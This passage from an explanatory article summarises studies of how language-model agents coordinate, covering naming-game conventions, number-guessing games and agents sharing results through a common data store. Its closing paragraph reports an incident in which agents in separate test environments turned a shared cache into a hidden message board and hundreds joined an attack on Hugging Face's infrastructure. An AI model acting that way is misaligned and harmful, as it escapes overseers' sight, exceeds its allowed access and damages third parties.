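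A better standard would be the best result the team could have achieved, which the robot study used, or the result of a single agent with all the information, which Li and colleagues used. Orlando and colleagues had neither, because nobody knows how closely an ideal campaign team would coordinate.

Most of the models in the maze and hidden-profile experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at discussion. But Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its ability to solve the tasks by itself reliably predicted how well its groups did.

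### How repeated interaction creates a convention

Agents can also coordinate by seeing what others do. In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each then sees the other's choice, and the game continues with new pairs.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that whole populations of language-model agents can settle on a single word this way. The population chose X over Y in all 40 runs, M over Q in all 40, and F over J in 24 of 40. The researchers count the last result as a bias too, but 40 fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

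*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers and a new co-author, gives more detail about what the agents knew. Each agent was told the scoring rules and instructed to maximise its own points. It could remember its last five meetings but was not told how many other agents there were or how its partners were chosen. The experiment involved no goal disclosure, because although agents had a reason to match whoever they met, nobody told them that they were part of a team or that the population should agree.

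They nearly always agreed anyway. The process resembles Lewis's account of conventions, in which past success gives people a reason to expect the same choice again. An agent that has just met three partners who said "X" has good reason to say "X" next time, and its choice becomes evidence for its next partner.

The number of agents affected which word won. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", yet groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of a hundred in 98%, and groups of a thousand in every run. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, where a slight tendency in how the model responds to mixed experiences can consistently decide it.

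Populations sometimes settled on the word that individual agents had initially liked less. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". So when a group always converges on the same option, its members may not have found that option salient at the start. They may have learned to expect it from one another.

For most of these results, Flint and colleagues first measured how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible history, then simulated populations using those probabilities. The simulations closely matched experiments that called the models directly. All agents in a population ran on the same model, so the results don't show whether agents running on different models would also reach a convention.

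A similar process could have helped the campaign agents, which fits Orlando and colleagues' explanation that they imitated whatever had worked for their teammates.

### When imitation doesn't help

Copying others works only when all the agents need to do the same thing. Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* used a guessing game that illustrates this. Each agent names a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see the other guesses or know how many agents there are.

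Suppose ten agents' guesses have to add up to 73, and all ten start by guessing 7. Their total is 70, which is too low. If they all raise their guess by one, the total is 80, which is too high, and if they all go back down, they will keep missing. They could succeed if three agents went up to 8 and the other seven stayed at 7, but they all get the same feedback, so they can't tell from it who should move.

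In Riedl's experiments, GPT-4.1 groups could solve the task, but each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Giving the agents personas and telling them to think about the others didn't significantly change how often groups of ten succeeded. The agents knew they were helping a group reach a target, but they had no list of teammates and couldn't tell what any particular agent had done.

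*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with people in the same game. Groups had up to 15 rounds to find the target. In some games they learned only the direction of the error, and in others its exact size. The table shows the average number of rounds for people and for two of the models, both instructed to reason step by step. The first figure in each cell is for direction only, and the second is for exact size.

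| Players in the group | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 9.3, then 4.3 | 6.7, then 5.0 | 7.2, then 10.3 |
| 4–7 | 10.8, then 8.7 | 10.5, then 8.4 | 10.0, then 14.6 |
| 10–17 | 12.9, then 11.1 | 12.6, then 12.0 | 14.1, then 14.8 |

People always did better when they knew the exact error. DeepSeek's model did about as well as people in several conditions, but Llama 3.3 did worse with the extra information. Knowing the exact error can hurt if each agent tries to correct all of it alone. When three agents learn that their total is 10 too high and each subtracts 10, the new total is 20 too low.

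The groups' reactions fit this explanation. When the total was 10 too high, people on average lowered it by about 8 in the next round, while models lowered it by about 14. People also changed their guesses less as they got closer to the target. In the largest groups, about 19% of people kept the same number throughout a game in which they learned the exact error. No model did this. By leaving the adjusting to others, these people divided the work without discussing it.

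People also usually got faster over a series of games, whereas the models improved little or not at all. The models in this comparison are old by the standards of late 2026, and DeepSeek's results suggest that not all of them have this weakness.

Memory of earlier steps didn't help in the fork game either. Hasan and BusiReddyGari let Gemini agents remember the previous three or five steps, and the agents still deadlocked about as often. But the benchmark counts a run as failed as soon as a deadlock occurs, so if all five agents pick up their left fork in the first step, the run fails before they have anything to remember.

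### Coordinating with an unknown partner

Observation can help even agents that don't know they have a partner. The clearest example is the shared data store in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Two agents each received half of an arithmetic problem. One had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Each had to submit the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

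The two agents in this experiment were also not told who shared their goals. They had the same goal, since both needed the same final answer, but neither knew that anyone else was working on it.

Agents running on GPT-6 Astra typically saved their own result, checked the shared store again, found the missing result and used it. Different researchers independently programmed two versions of the experiment, and both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs of one version and 47 of 50 of the other. When each agent had a private store, the agents still saved their results but none succeeded, so success depended on access to each other's work.

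The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal here too. It advised the agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without this advice, the agents read each other's entries in only 1 of 50 runs in each version. They looked in the store only once, at the start, when it was empty. In an earlier test with different wording and a lower reasoning setting, both agents succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs.

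Other models failed at a different step. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents seldom saved their results, but when the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, the agents found them and answered correctly in every run.

The researchers began this work after an incident in July 2026, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated. Agents in separate OpenAI test environments noticed traces of one another in a shared software cache, then turned part of it into a message board and used it to organise. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, roughly 700 of which took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had found one another by observation before they began discussing what to do.
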